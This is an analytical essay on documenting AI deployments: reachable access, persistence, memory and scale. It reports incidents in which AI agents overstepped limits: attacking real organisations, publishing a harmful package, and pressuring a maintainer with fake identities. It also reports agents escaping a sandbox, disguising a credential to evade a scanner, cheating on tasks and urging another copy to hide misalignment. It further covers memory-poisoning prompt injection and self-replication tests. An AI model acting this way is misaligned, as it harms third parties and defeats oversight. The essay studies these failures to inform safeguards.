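### A coding agent with one stored credential

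Suppose a company wants an AI agent to fix bugs in one of its projects. It gives the agent a shell (a command line) inside a sandbox, network access to a public registry of reusable software packages, and one stored credential for the project's code repository. The agent is allowed to edit the project's code, install the packages it needs and submit its changes. This is all normal, and a programmer would need the same access and permissions.

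| Step | What comes within reach | What leads there |
|---|---|---|
| **Given** | Files in the sandbox; the package registry; the project's repository | The shell; the network route; the credential |
| **1** | The company's build server | It runs whatever code is in the repository |
| **2** | The company's other repositories; its publishing account at the registry; its live service | The build server holds credentials for all three |
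| **3** | Outside computers that install the company's packages; the customer database | The publishing account; the live service |

The company gave the agent three things, but the agent can reach nine. Nobody decided that a bug-fixing agent should have a path to the customer database. Somebody set up each link for a good reason, probably before the company had any agents, when only its own programmers could change the repository.

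The length of the reachable list depends almost entirely on the link to the build server. If a person has to approve each change before the server runs it, the list goes back to three, as long as that person reads the changes. If the company removes the live service's credential from the build server, the list shrinks to seven. If it only tells the agent to leave the build server alone, the list stays at nine. The agent's credential is the same in all these cases, so a profile that recorded only "one credential, one repository" would not show the difference.

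Content also reaches the agent through the registry. Packages contain code written by strangers, and their documentation may include text meant to make an AI agent follow a stranger's instructions, a technique known as prompt injection. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra resists this significantly better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but that resistance is a property of the model, and such text can still reach the agent through the registry. A diagram of these connections should show the arrow between the agent and the registry pointing both ways.

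Such a diagram can overstate the risk, because a weak model might never find the paths it shows. It can also miss risks, since it includes only the links that the person who drew it knows about. The company should therefore also test the connections from inside the sandbox, in case a route believed to be closed is open.

### Anthropic's review and other incidents

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic responded by reviewing 141,006 of its own test runs for similar incidents. Its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) identifies six runs in which Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. All six were hacking exercises in environments built by Irregular, an outside testing company. The instructions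 described the environments as simulations without internet access, but they had access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the exercise's fictional target, and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped after concluding that the target was real. Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful package on a public registry, where it was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages, and the model used credentials from that system to go further into the company's infrastructure. Anthropic notes that the model had not known this company existed. This is much like the last step in the coding agent's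 table, where a published package reaches computers unconnected to the agent or its operator.

The given list was wrong in every case, and the permitted list was incomplete. In a later, more thorough assessment, Anthropic says that none of the prompts stated which systems were in scope. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was allowed to attack, partly because it could reach the company from the exercise network. When Anthropic reran parts of the exercise with added clues that the attack was unauthorised, the model went ahead significantly less often.

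Clearer permissions might have done less to stop Mythos 5. When Anthropic edited the model's transcript to make it more obvious that the internet was real, its behaviour did not change meaningfully until the evidence was unambiguous. In July, the company had said that the incidents were closer to operational failures than to failures of alignment. It now describes two kinds of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and recklessness, in which they kept pursuing the task even when this could cause harm. It also believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. These findings are compatible, because the lack of isolation made the attacks possible and the models' tendencies explain why they carried them out.

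A search of old records can establish that something happened, but it is a poor way to estimate how often. The 141,006 runs were those in which Anthropic thought a model *could* have obtained internet access, so dividing the six runs by that total, which gives about 0.004%, is not a reliable estimate of the rate. The search also missed a set of transcripts with internet access, which Anthropic found in August. They included a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents of similar or worse severity.

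The incidents also don't show which model is safest. The research model was the only one of the three in the July disclosure to stop after recognising that its target was real, which Anthropic initially found somewhat reassuring. But when Anthropic reran the model from different points in the same transcript, it usually continued the attack. Anthropic later built a simulated version of the task, which gives a better comparison. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, against roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so it is hard to know what they would do on a real network.

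Other companies' models had the same problem at Irregular. OpenAI (2026) reported in August that a misconfiguration had given its models internet access during an exercise that Irregular had meant to isolate. Here too the fictional target shared its name with a real site. A model broke into the real site through a basic flaw, then operated the site with credentials it found. Irregular also told OpenAI about related incidents involving other AI companies in the same testing environment. Because models from separate companies failed in the same environment, the environment is the obvious thing to suspect, although all of these models had also been told to attack something.

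Much less is public about a case in Australia. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese confirmed in September 2026 that an OpenAI agent had broken into a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and accessed both public and non-public files. This is good evidence that the agent could reach the portal, but it doesn't show whether the operators had knowingly given it a route to outside sites, or what they had told it about using one. Without those two facts, it is hard to say whether the main failure was in the agent's connections, its instructions or its own behaviour.

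### AISI's tests on the live internet and in simulation

The internet was open by mistake at Irregular, but AISI deliberately turned on access for a set of runs in late July so that agents could download tools, as a human attacker would. It also switched off the companies' filters against cyber misuse to measure the most the models could do. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of seven models on two simulated networks. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

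No agent escaped from the sandbox or needed to, because AISI had given them an internet connection. The list of what the agents were given was exactly what AISI intended, but the permissions did not cover everything on it. OpenAI explains that the prompt identified the networks the agents could attack and named several systems as out of scope, but contained no rules for using the internet. AISI meant the connection for downloading tools, but some agents used it to contact people. In some runs, a faulty prompt also gave the impression that the task had no solution within its scope. This explains only part of the behaviour, because agents in other runs acted the same way despite having the instructions they needed to solve the task properly.

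The design shows what can happen when a capable agent has a hard task, an open connection and no filters, but it is weaker as a comparison of models. Mythos 5 took seventeen of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). But the runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions in public places, and later agents found and used them. Sol's actions included reusing a credential that another company's agent had left behind. If the first agent had behaved differently, several of the later runs might have gone differently too. AISI also does not know how likely the behaviour would be in other settings, or how far the models treated the internet as part of a fictional exercise.

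AISI then built a simulation to study this kind of behaviour without putting anyone at risk. It tested GPT-6 Astra there before release, again with the cyber filters off. Help Net Security reports that GPT-5.5 never completed an attack on software outside the test's scope, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs and Astra in 29.2%. When AISI narrowed the instructions to limit the exercise to a list of local systems, Astra still occasionally carried out a full attack on targets on the simulated internet.

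Astra often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A permissions entry should therefore name who can grant an exception, and the system that handles requests should refuse by default when that person is away.

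Because the models faced the same simulated situation, this is much better evidence of a difference between them than the live incident. It is weaker evidence of how often Astra would do such things in ordinary use. According to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, the model had a summary of earlier failed attempts before it proposed the attack, so AISI was testing it when it had an unusually strong incentive to break the rules. Completing an attack takes skill as well as willingness, and part of the gap between Astra and GPT-5.5 may be due to the older model's weaker skills. AISI considers the main limitation to be that the model may have noticed signs of the simulation and behaved differently because of them.

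OpenAI's own tests rank Astra and Sol in the opposite order. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a post by a software security company, quotes OpenAI's finding that Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. In its system card for Astra, OpenAI also describes the newer model as better at staying within its authorised scope. Both sets of results could be correct, because a model may respect clear limits in one kind of task and look for ways around them in another. But AISI's result means that a 0% score in one test is weak grounds for trusting Astra with an open network connection. A profile that cites such a score should therefore record what the test prohibited and which tools the testers supplied.

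The list of what a system was given can be wrong even with the internet off. In December AISI reported that two versions of Astra had solved Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences, in every run that finished. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes AISI's statement that a misconfiguration had given the models more initial access to internal systems than it intended. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that the router fault let a model reach protected services without first breaking into the machines on the network's edge. The test is therefore strong evidence of what these models can do from inside such a network, but weak evidence that they could get in from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting positions separately.

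### Whether a model without tools can act through people

All of this assumes that a system acts through its connections. A critic could reply that a model with no tools can still affect the world, because people act on its answers. A chatbot with no access to a network can take it down by giving the network's administrator a faulty command. On this view, a profile that lists "none" under affordances is wrong for any system that somebody uses.

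Sharkey and colleagues agree with the critic on this point. Their framework lists monitors, and the people looking at them, among the interfaces through which a system acts. They also describe a dangerous system whose only contact with the outside world is a terminal that researchers use to talk to it. If the system is capable enough, it might manipulate the researchers into giving it internet access, so its reachable capabilities would be dangerously large even though its contextual capabilities were small.

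Laws that apply only to automated decisions can miss systems that act through the people who approve their suggestions. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (2019) discusses limiting rules to systems that make decisions "without human involvement", which would exclude any system that only makes suggestions and leaves the final decision to people. The exclusion is reasonable if people consider the suggestions properly. But suppose a clerk has to approve 400 of them in an eight-hour day, or one every 72 seconds. If the clerk has learned that the system is usually right, they may do little more than click to approve. The system then has most of the clerk's powers in practice without formally having any.

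Tools still matter, because a model without them depends on people, who can refuse to act for it. The maintainer in AISI's live incident rejected the harmful code, although AISI admits that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow. According to Punto Informatico, the reviewer in AISI's simulation of Astra approved harmful code after the model built trust with harmless contributions and supporting comments from fake identities. Astra needed tools to create those identities. A model that could only answer questions would have had to persuade someone to create them, which would have been slower and given that person a chance to become suspicious. Relying on people also limits how much a system can do in a day, since each action has to wait for somebody to carry it out.

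The objection is therefore a good reason to add people to the affordances entry. For a chatbot without tools, the entry should record who acts on its answers, what they have the power to do, and whether they check the answers first. A student using the chatbot to revise for an exam adds almost nothing to the reachable list, but an administrator who pastes its commands into a live server without reading them adds everything the administrator's account can open. The profile should list that account as if the company had given it to the system.

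## Recording how long a system runs and what it carries forward

After affordances and permissions, a deployment profile records persistence, which depends on what happens during and after a session. A session is one continuous period of use, such as a conversation with a chatbot or a single job for an agent. During a session, the model works from its context window, the limited amount of text it can take into account at once. That text is lost when the session ends, except for anything the system or a person has saved.

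### Three kinds of persistence

| Kind | Example | What ends it | What to record |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Length of one run** | An agent works on a bug for nine hours | The task finishes, the run reaches a limit, or somebody stops it | Longest run allowed, in hours, steps and tokens; how often anyone checks it |
| **Memory between sessions** | An assistant keeps a note that a reader prefers large print | Somebody deletes the note and anything derived from it | What the system stores; who can add to it, read it and delete it |
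| **Processes and stored weights** | A script that an agent scheduled runs every night | Somebody finds it and stops or deletes it | Everything that remains after the session; who can shut it down |

A system can have any of these without the others. An agent may run for a week and keep nothing afterwards, while a chatbot may answer in two seconds but rely on a note from last year. The nightly script can continue for months without any model running.

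Like much research on memory, *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) distinguishes short-term memory, which lasts only for the session, from long-term memory, which the agent stores and retrieves in later sessions. A system without long-term memory of this kind can still carry state forward. A coding agent may save its plan in a text file, leave comments in the code or open a ticket about unfinished work, then read them in the next session. Agents in AISI's live-internet tests passed on accounts and instructions in a similar way.

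Switching off a memory feature is therefore weak evidence that a system starts afresh. It is better to list everything a session can write to and everything a later session can read, because the system can carry state through anything on both lists. For the coding agent, that includes the whole repository. State can also pass through people, for example when a programmer copies the agent's code into another project, and no list of files will show this.

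### The arithmetic of a long run

Suppose that at each step of a run, such as a command or a web request, there is a chance *q* that the system does something unwanted. If *q* stays the same and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one unwanted action in *k* steps is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*

This has the same form as the calculation for the number of users.

| Assumed *q* | 50 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
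|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.05% | 1% | 9.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.9% | 63% | over 99.9% |

If *q* is one in 10,000, a 50-step job will almost always go well, but a 10,000-step job probably won't. The formula counts only steps, so it gives the same answer for 200 runs of 50 steps as for one run of 10,000.

By the same arithmetic, short tests can miss problems that appear in long runs. A hundred tests of 50 steps each make 5,000 steps, and if *q* is one in 10,000, there is a 61% chance that none of them will show an unwanted action. To keep the risk of an unwanted action in a 10,000-step run to 1%, *q* would have to be about one in a million. A company would need about three million steps without an unwanted action to be 95% confident that *q* was that low.

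In real runs *q* changes from step to step, so the chance over *k* steps becomes 1 − (1 − *q*₁)(1 − *q*₂)…(1 − *q*ₖ). Retrying after a block raises this chance. If each attempt to get round a barrier has a 1% chance of success, an agent that makes 300 attempts has a 95% chance of getting through. Forgetting also raises it. If an agent loses an important instruction halfway through a 10,000-step run and *q* rises from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000, the chance over the whole run rises from 63% to 99.6%.

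Correction during the run lowers the risk. A monitor that stops nine out of ten unwanted actions before they take effect reduces *q* from one in 10,000 to one in 100,000, and the risk over 10,000 steps falls to 9.5%. The agent may also correct its own mistakes, for instance by restoring a file it should not have deleted. METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) attributes much of the growth in the length of tasks models can complete to their being more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes. But an agent that is good at recovering from a failed command is probably also good at getting around a block.

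### Instructions that fade or disappear

An agent can stop following an instruction that is still in its context window. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, tested 12 models on a scripted debugging job in 4,416 trials. Early in the job, each model read a file with eight rules. Three required something, such as an incident number in every response, and five prohibited something, such as bullet points. In the main condition, Gamage also loaded descriptions of 20 cloud tools, adding about 10,000 tokens.

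Mistral Large 3 obeyed the ban on bullet points in 73% of trials at turn 5 and 33% at turn 16, yet it included the required incident number every time. Three of the four models for which Gamage had data on individual rules showed this difference between prohibitions and requirements. The fourth, Gemma 4 31B, obeyed almost all the rules throughout. Gamage chose formatting rules because software can check them exactly, and acknowledges that nobody has tested whether models would stop obeying a ban on revealing passwords at the same rate. The result is still a good reason not to judge a long run by whether the agent keeps filling in the required fields. Failures also rose with the amount of text in the context window but hardly at all with the number of turns, so the profile should record tokens as well as hours.

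An instruction can also drop out of the context window. When a history gets too long, the software around the model often replaces the older part with a summary, a step called compaction. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, gave seven models a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, and later asked them to break it. No model broke the rule while it was in the context window. After one compaction, the models broke it in 30% of episodes. Chen then checked the summaries for five of the models, including some in which an attacker had tried to get the rule left out. The violation rate was 38% when the rule was missing from the summary and zero when it was included.

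The best evidence that the missing rule caused the violations is a test on one model, GLM-5.1. It broke the rule 60% of the time when Chen removed the rule from its summary, and never when Chen put it back. The 30% figure is less informative about ordinary use because Chen deliberately made the summaries very short. In a separate comparison, violations rose from 7% to 28% when the summary limit dropped from 300 words to 15.

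Compaction mostly made models more likely to break rules specific to an organisation, such as a spending limit. It had much less effect on things that models tend to refuse anyway, such as disclosing a customer's social security number. When Chen's software inserted the rule again after each compaction, using about 47 tokens, violations fell to zero. Compaction also did no damage when the rule was in the system message, a set of standing instructions that the software excluded from compaction. A profile should therefore record where each important rule is kept and whether compaction can remove it.

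A long context can make a model either more or less likely to refuse harmful requests. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) found that with 200,000 tokens of context, Grok 4 Fast's refusal rate for such requests fell from about 80% to about 10%, while GPT-4.1-nano's rose from about 5% to about 40%. Some models also became much worse at both harmless and harmful tasks by 100,000 tokens. A company therefore has to test how refusals change in each model at the context length it plans to use.

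### OpenAI's long-running model

The fullest public account of a long-running system going wrong is OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on July 20, 2026. It describes a general-purpose model designed to work on its own for very long periods. About two months earlier, OpenAI had announced that this model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. During limited, monitored internal use of the model, OpenAI saw failures that its existing evaluations had missed.

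One failure happened during a test based on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a significant improvement. It had been told to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but it followed the contest's instructions to submit code publicly on GitHub. Its sandbox was supposed to block outside access, and earlier models had given up at this point. This model spent an hour looking for a weakness, found one and submitted the code. A ten-minute test would probably have shown only that the model failed to get out.

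In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it was working on. When a security scanner blocked the attempt, the model disguised a credential to get past the scanner, and wrote in its comments and reasoning that this was the purpose. OpenAI argues that approving or blocking single actions is not enough for such systems, because each step can look acceptable even if the sequence leads to an outcome nobody would have approved.

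OpenAI paused access to the model and turned the failures into new evaluations. It had found that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long runs, so it trained the model to remember them better. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole run instead of one action at a time. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether the work should continue. OpenAI also made long sessions easier for users to inspect.

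OpenAI then replayed a few of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and that those they missed were all of low severity. In one missed case, the model issued a command that would have killed every process it was allowed to stop on a machine, but the command timed out. OpenAI may have been right to call the outcome minor, but the outcome was partly luck. The company restored limited internal access and, at the time of writing, had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since.

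OpenAI quickly closed the public code submission, but other contestants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries. Six successive records cite it. One came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which the company Prime Intellect was testing on the contest and which credited the OpenAI model's submission. The method was harmless and improved the contest, but harmful code would have been no easier to recall. The case shows how a model's work can keep spreading through other people's projects after its developer has withdrawn the work and paused the model.

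OpenAI deserves credit for publishing unflattering details, including the model's stated intention to get past the scanner. But readers cannot tell from its account how often the failures occurred, because OpenAI gives neither the number of runs nor their length. They also cannot tell whether the monitoring caught every failure, since the account would omit any that went unnoticed. The replay is weak evidence that the safeguards work, because it covered few cases, OpenAI gives no figures, and, as OpenAI notes, the model would not necessarily attempt the same action again. OpenAI also selected the examples, and its conclusion that limited deployment followed by correction is a sound method supports the way it already releases models.

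An outside check can help, within limits. In June 2026, METR (2026) published an evaluation of a different OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had shared some internal incidents for the evaluation, including one in which the model had tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported such behaviour. It added that if future models appeared to misbehave less, they might have learned to evade monitoring, and that a pre-release test without deep access to the company's internal systems could not determine whether they had. OpenAI had the right to review the post. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but advises readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

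### What METR's time horizon measures

METR's time horizon is easily mistaken for the length of time an agent can work alone. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it by the difficulty of tasks, measured by how long they take a human expert. A model's 50% time horizon is the human task length at which METR predicts that it will succeed half the time. To estimate it, METR gives an agent more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with six runs of each, and fits a curve to the results. If *t* is the time the task takes a person and *h* is the 50% time horizon, the predicted chance of success has the form

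1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

where *β* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half.

An agent with a two-hour horizon may need only twenty minutes for a task that takes a person two hours, since agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. It may also run for two days and achieve nothing. A long series of small jobs doesn't count as a long task either, so METR would treat a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. METR bases task lengths on the times of skilled people who don't know the project, so an eight-hour task is closer to a day's work for a new contractor than for an experienced employee. The tasks are also tidier than most real work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring.

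The measure has become much less useful for the strongest models. Since May 2026, METR has warned that results above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Cheating is another difficulty. METR detected more of it by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

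| How METR treats the cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement. The range is wide partly because discarding the attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. In a deployment profile, a time horizon should be listed with the other capability results, along with its date and a note on how the testers scored cheating. The persistence entry should list the hours and steps the company allows.

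### False entries in stored memory

An agent can lose track of a good instruction during a long run. Stored memory adds another risk, because it can preserve a bad instruction. In ordinary prompt injection, text from a third party affects the session in which the agent reads it. If the agent saves that text as a fact or a preference, it can affect later sessions too, when the original document is no longer in the agent's context.

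*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) tested this on six models. The researchers hid instructions in documents such as news articles, legal filings and code to make the assistant save a false memory about its user, for example that the user always wants exported files uploaded to a certain address. They measured separately whether the system saved the memory and retrieved it in a new session, and whether the model then acted on it.

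The attack succeeds only if all three stages do, so multiplying their chances of success gives a rough estimate of the overall chance. These results are for memories meant to change an agent's actions, where a separate program manages the memory and the later task is on a related subject.

| Model | Saved | Retrieved | Acted on once retrieved | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | 5.5% | 94% | 60% | About 3% |
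| **DeepSeek V4-Pro** | 82.5% | 95% | 80% | About 63% |

Pulipaka and colleagues emphasise that, across all six models, the model acted on a retrieved memory in 60% to 89% of related agent tasks. This figure leaves out attacks that failed at an earlier stage. Their end-to-end estimates include those failures, so they are a better guide to the risk. They range from 3% to 66% for related tasks and are at most 5% for unrelated ones. The researchers also took some attacks that had already succeeded and tried them on the companies' public websites, where 24 of 25 worked on ChatGPT and 24 of 25 on Claude. Because the attacks were selected this way, the results show that the problem exists in real products but not how common it is.

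Warnings in the assistant's instructions helped some models a great deal but did not reliably stop an attacker who adapted to them. With Kimi K2.6, one set of warnings held the rate of saved false memories about preferences and behaviour to 6.2%, but the rate rose to 64.6% after the researchers redesigned the attack with knowledge of the defence.

Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, followed false memories for longer. They built 155 sequences of sessions in which an agent did office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, and tested the agent with five different memory systems. In each run they corrupted one tool result, usually in the first session, and did not intervene again. In runs that stayed within one type of work, an agent using GPT-5.6 Luna carried out the aim of an unoptimised attack in at least one later session in 14.5% to 45.7% of runs, depending on the memory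 system. Optimising the attack for each system raised the range to 30.1% to 71.0%.

A fuller memory offered some protection. When Yang and colleagues first loaded about 50 sessions of harmless conversation, the false entry competed with many others for retrieval, and the agent acted on it in at most 5.3% of later tasks. The rate for one memory system, Letta, fell to zero, although it had been the highest in comparable runs without that history. But a low rate per task can add up over a long sequence, just as a low rate per step can over a long run. With another system, Memora, 45.2% of runs had at least one affected session.

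Yang and colleagues also found that false entries spread. An agent that acts on one may save a record of what it did, and that record can then prompt the same action again, so deleting the original entry may not be enough. A company should be able to trace which entries came from which document, and to restore the memory to a date before the agent read that document. The success of such attacks varies so much with the memory software that the profile should name that software and its version, as well as the model.

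### Self-replication and what remains after a session

Processes and stored weights can outlast both a session and its memory. In the most extreme case, a system would copy its own weights to a new computer and keep running there, so ending the original session would no longer stop it. AISI tests for the skills this would take with RepliBench, a set of tasks that covers obtaining computing resources, copying weights out of a secured system, starting a copy elsewhere and keeping it running.

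AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, puts the success rate on its self-replication evaluations at 5% in 2023 and 60% in 2025. AISI cautions that it saw these abilities improve "only in controlled, simplified environments". It ran the tasks in a sandbox and, where possible, simulated services such as payment processors and cloud providers. A real provider might ask for identity documents, notice an unpaid bill or close a suspicious account. At the time, AISI had no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously. Its findings cover models released up to October 2025, so they are weak evidence about the stronger models that followed.

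The tasks test only parts of the process. As AISI explains, a model that fails some of them probably cannot replicate on its own, but a model that passes them all may still be unable to put the parts together. High scores therefore remove a reason to doubt that a model can replicate, but they don't prove that it can. To find out more, AISI would have to test the whole sequence under more realistic conditions, which would need very careful containment.

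Most systems leave things behind, such as scheduled scripts, rented servers, open accounts and saved copies of the weights. A script may keep using a password for months after everyone has forgotten the agent that wrote it. The profile should list each of these with the name of a person who can shut it down, and that person should check the list against what is running.

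## Recording how many copies run and whether they interact

Scale, the last dimension in a deployment profile, is hard to record as a single number. A company can count the copies running at once, the tasks they finish in a day, the tokens they process in a day, or the people available to review each copy's work.

| Measure | What it is useful for | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| **Copies running at once** | Judging how many could fail or interact at the same moment | A slow copy counts as much as a fast one |
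| **Tasks per day** | Judging how much work reaches the outside world | A task may be one email or a week of research |
| **Tokens per day** | Comparing companies and estimating hardware needs | The total includes text that a copy only rereads |
| **Human reviewers per copy** | Judging how closely people can watch | A reviewer may approve work without reading it |

Task length links the first two measures. The number of copies running at once is the number of tasks started each hour multiplied by the hours each one takes. A company that starts 2,000 half-hour tasks an hour has 1,000 copies running at any moment. If the tasks grow to five hours each, it needs 10,000 copies to finish the same number per day.

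Token counts can make agents look busier than they are. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* gives figures from OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many companies' models. In August 2026, agents on OpenRouter used 7.3 trillion tokens and people used 1.4 trillion. But more than 85% of the agents' tokens came from cached prompts, which are mostly earlier text that the agent processes again. That leaves at most about 1.1 trillion new tokens. A profile should therefore list new and cached tokens separately.

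### How many copies a cluster can run

A model writes one token at a time. Each token takes about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for every active parameter (every weight the model uses for that token). With *A* active parameters, a copy that writes *r* tokens per second therefore needs 2·*A*·*r* operations per second. If a cluster of chips can do *C* operations per second at its peak, and the software puts a share *u* of that to use, the cluster delivers *C*·*u*. Dividing what the cluster delivers by what one copy needs gives the number of copies:

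*N* = *C*·*u* / (2·*A*·*r*)

Suppose *C* is 10^20 operations per second. That is about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips, at the 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second listed in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. If *u* is 0.1, *A* is 10^11 and *r* is 50, the cluster delivers 10^19 operations per second and each copy needs 10^13, so *N* is one million. Doubling the model's active parameters or the speed of each copy halves *N*.

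Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* offers a rough check. It estimates that around the time of GPT-5, OpenAI's hardware for running models was equivalent to 480,000 H100s. With the same values for *u*, *A* and *r*, the formula gives 9.5 million copies. Epoch AI also made an estimate from usage, assuming about four billion ChatGPT messages a day at 4,000 tokens each, plus a quarter more for the API, for a total of 20 trillion tokens a day. That would keep 4.6 million copies writing at 50 tokens per second. The two results differ by a factor of about two, which is close for figures this uncertain. The usage-based result should be lower because a company rarely uses all its capacity.

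Epoch AI's main estimate is 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. A digital worker is an amount of work, not a running copy, and most of the range comes from uncertainty about how many tokens equal a person's working day. Epoch AI estimates 240,000 tokens based on the speed of human thought, and 800,000 to 8 million based on GPT-5's token use on METR's software tasks. A copy that writes 50 tokens per second for 24 hours produces 4.3 million tokens. On tasks the model can do, that copy could therefore count as anywhere from about half a worker to eighteen workers.

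The formula leaves out memory. While a copy works, the chips hold a stored form of everything in its context window, called the KV cache, and this grows with every token. If *M* is the cluster's total memory, *W* the part that holds the model's weights, *k* the bytes of cache per token and *L* the number of tokens in each copy's context, memory allows at most

*N* = (*M* − *W*) / (*k*·*L*)

The 50,000 H100s have 80 gigabytes of memory each, or four million gigabytes in all. Suppose the weights take half of that and each token of context takes 50 kilobytes. With 8,000 tokens of context per copy, five million copies fit, so computing power remains the limit. With 262,000 tokens, each copy needs about 13 gigabytes and only about 150,000 fit, far fewer than a million.

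Contexts of both sizes are realistic. In Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming*, ordinary requests have 8,000 input tokens and the longer kind of agent request has 128,000. The Russian article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) describes an Epoch AI index of how many agent requests a chip can serve at once, assuming 262,000 tokens are already in the cache. By that index, the capacity of all AI chips sold grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while their peak computing power grew only 2.6-fold, because newer chips are better at serving such requests. Even an estimate that allows for memory can be too high. In Epoch AI's comparison, the measured throughput of the open model Kimi K3 on Nvidia's GB300 chips was about half what the index predicted.

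Where possible, it is better for a company to measure how many copies its hardware can run at once than to calculate the number. Artificial Analysis, which benchmarks AI models and hardware, replays real coding-agent sessions on a system to find the largest number of agents the system can run at once without any becoming too slow. It reports the result per megawatt.

### Toby Ord's argument about early copies

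Long reasoning also lowers the number of copies a company can run, because a model that thinks for longer uses more tokens on each task. This matters most on the day a new model is ready. Training a leading model takes a vast number of chips, which the company can then use to run it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, estimated in 2024 that they could run millions of copies. But Ord (2025) argues in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that if the new model gets its ability from using 100 times more computing power on each task, the same chips can run only 1% as many copies.

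The hundredfold cost can affect the formula in two ways. If each copy writes 100 times faster so that users don't have to wait, *N* falls to 1% of its earlier value. If the speed stays the same, *N* doesn't change, but each task takes 100 times longer. The company finishes 1% as many tasks per day in both cases, so Ord's conclusion holds for the amount of work even where it fails for the number of copies.

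The argument weakens the case for a well-known scenario in which the first human-level system immediately becomes an enormous workforce. *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* applies it to a version of the scenario with several hundred million copies, and notes that OpenAI's o3 cost about $3,000 per task at its highest setting. At that price, a million tasks would cost $3 billion.

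This limit may not last long. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* summarises research that found the cost of a given level of AI performance falling 13-fold per year since 2023. At that rate, a hundredfold cost difference would disappear in less than two years. Epoch AI also estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once on frontier models. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* adds that a company may instead spend the extra computing power during training, using a slow, expensive model to produce data for the next one. The next model might then be cheap to run from the start. Ord's argument is therefore a good reason to expect few copies of an expensive model at first, but it doesn't justify planning on there being few a year later.

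### Many short runs and one long run

More copies give rare behaviour more chances to occur. If each step again has a chance *q* of an unwanted action, the chance that 200 independent runs of 50 steps have none is

((1 − *q*)^50)^200 = (1 − *q*)^10,000

which is also the chance for a single run of 10,000 steps. A company that shortens its runs but starts more of them has not reduced the risk of an unwanted action.

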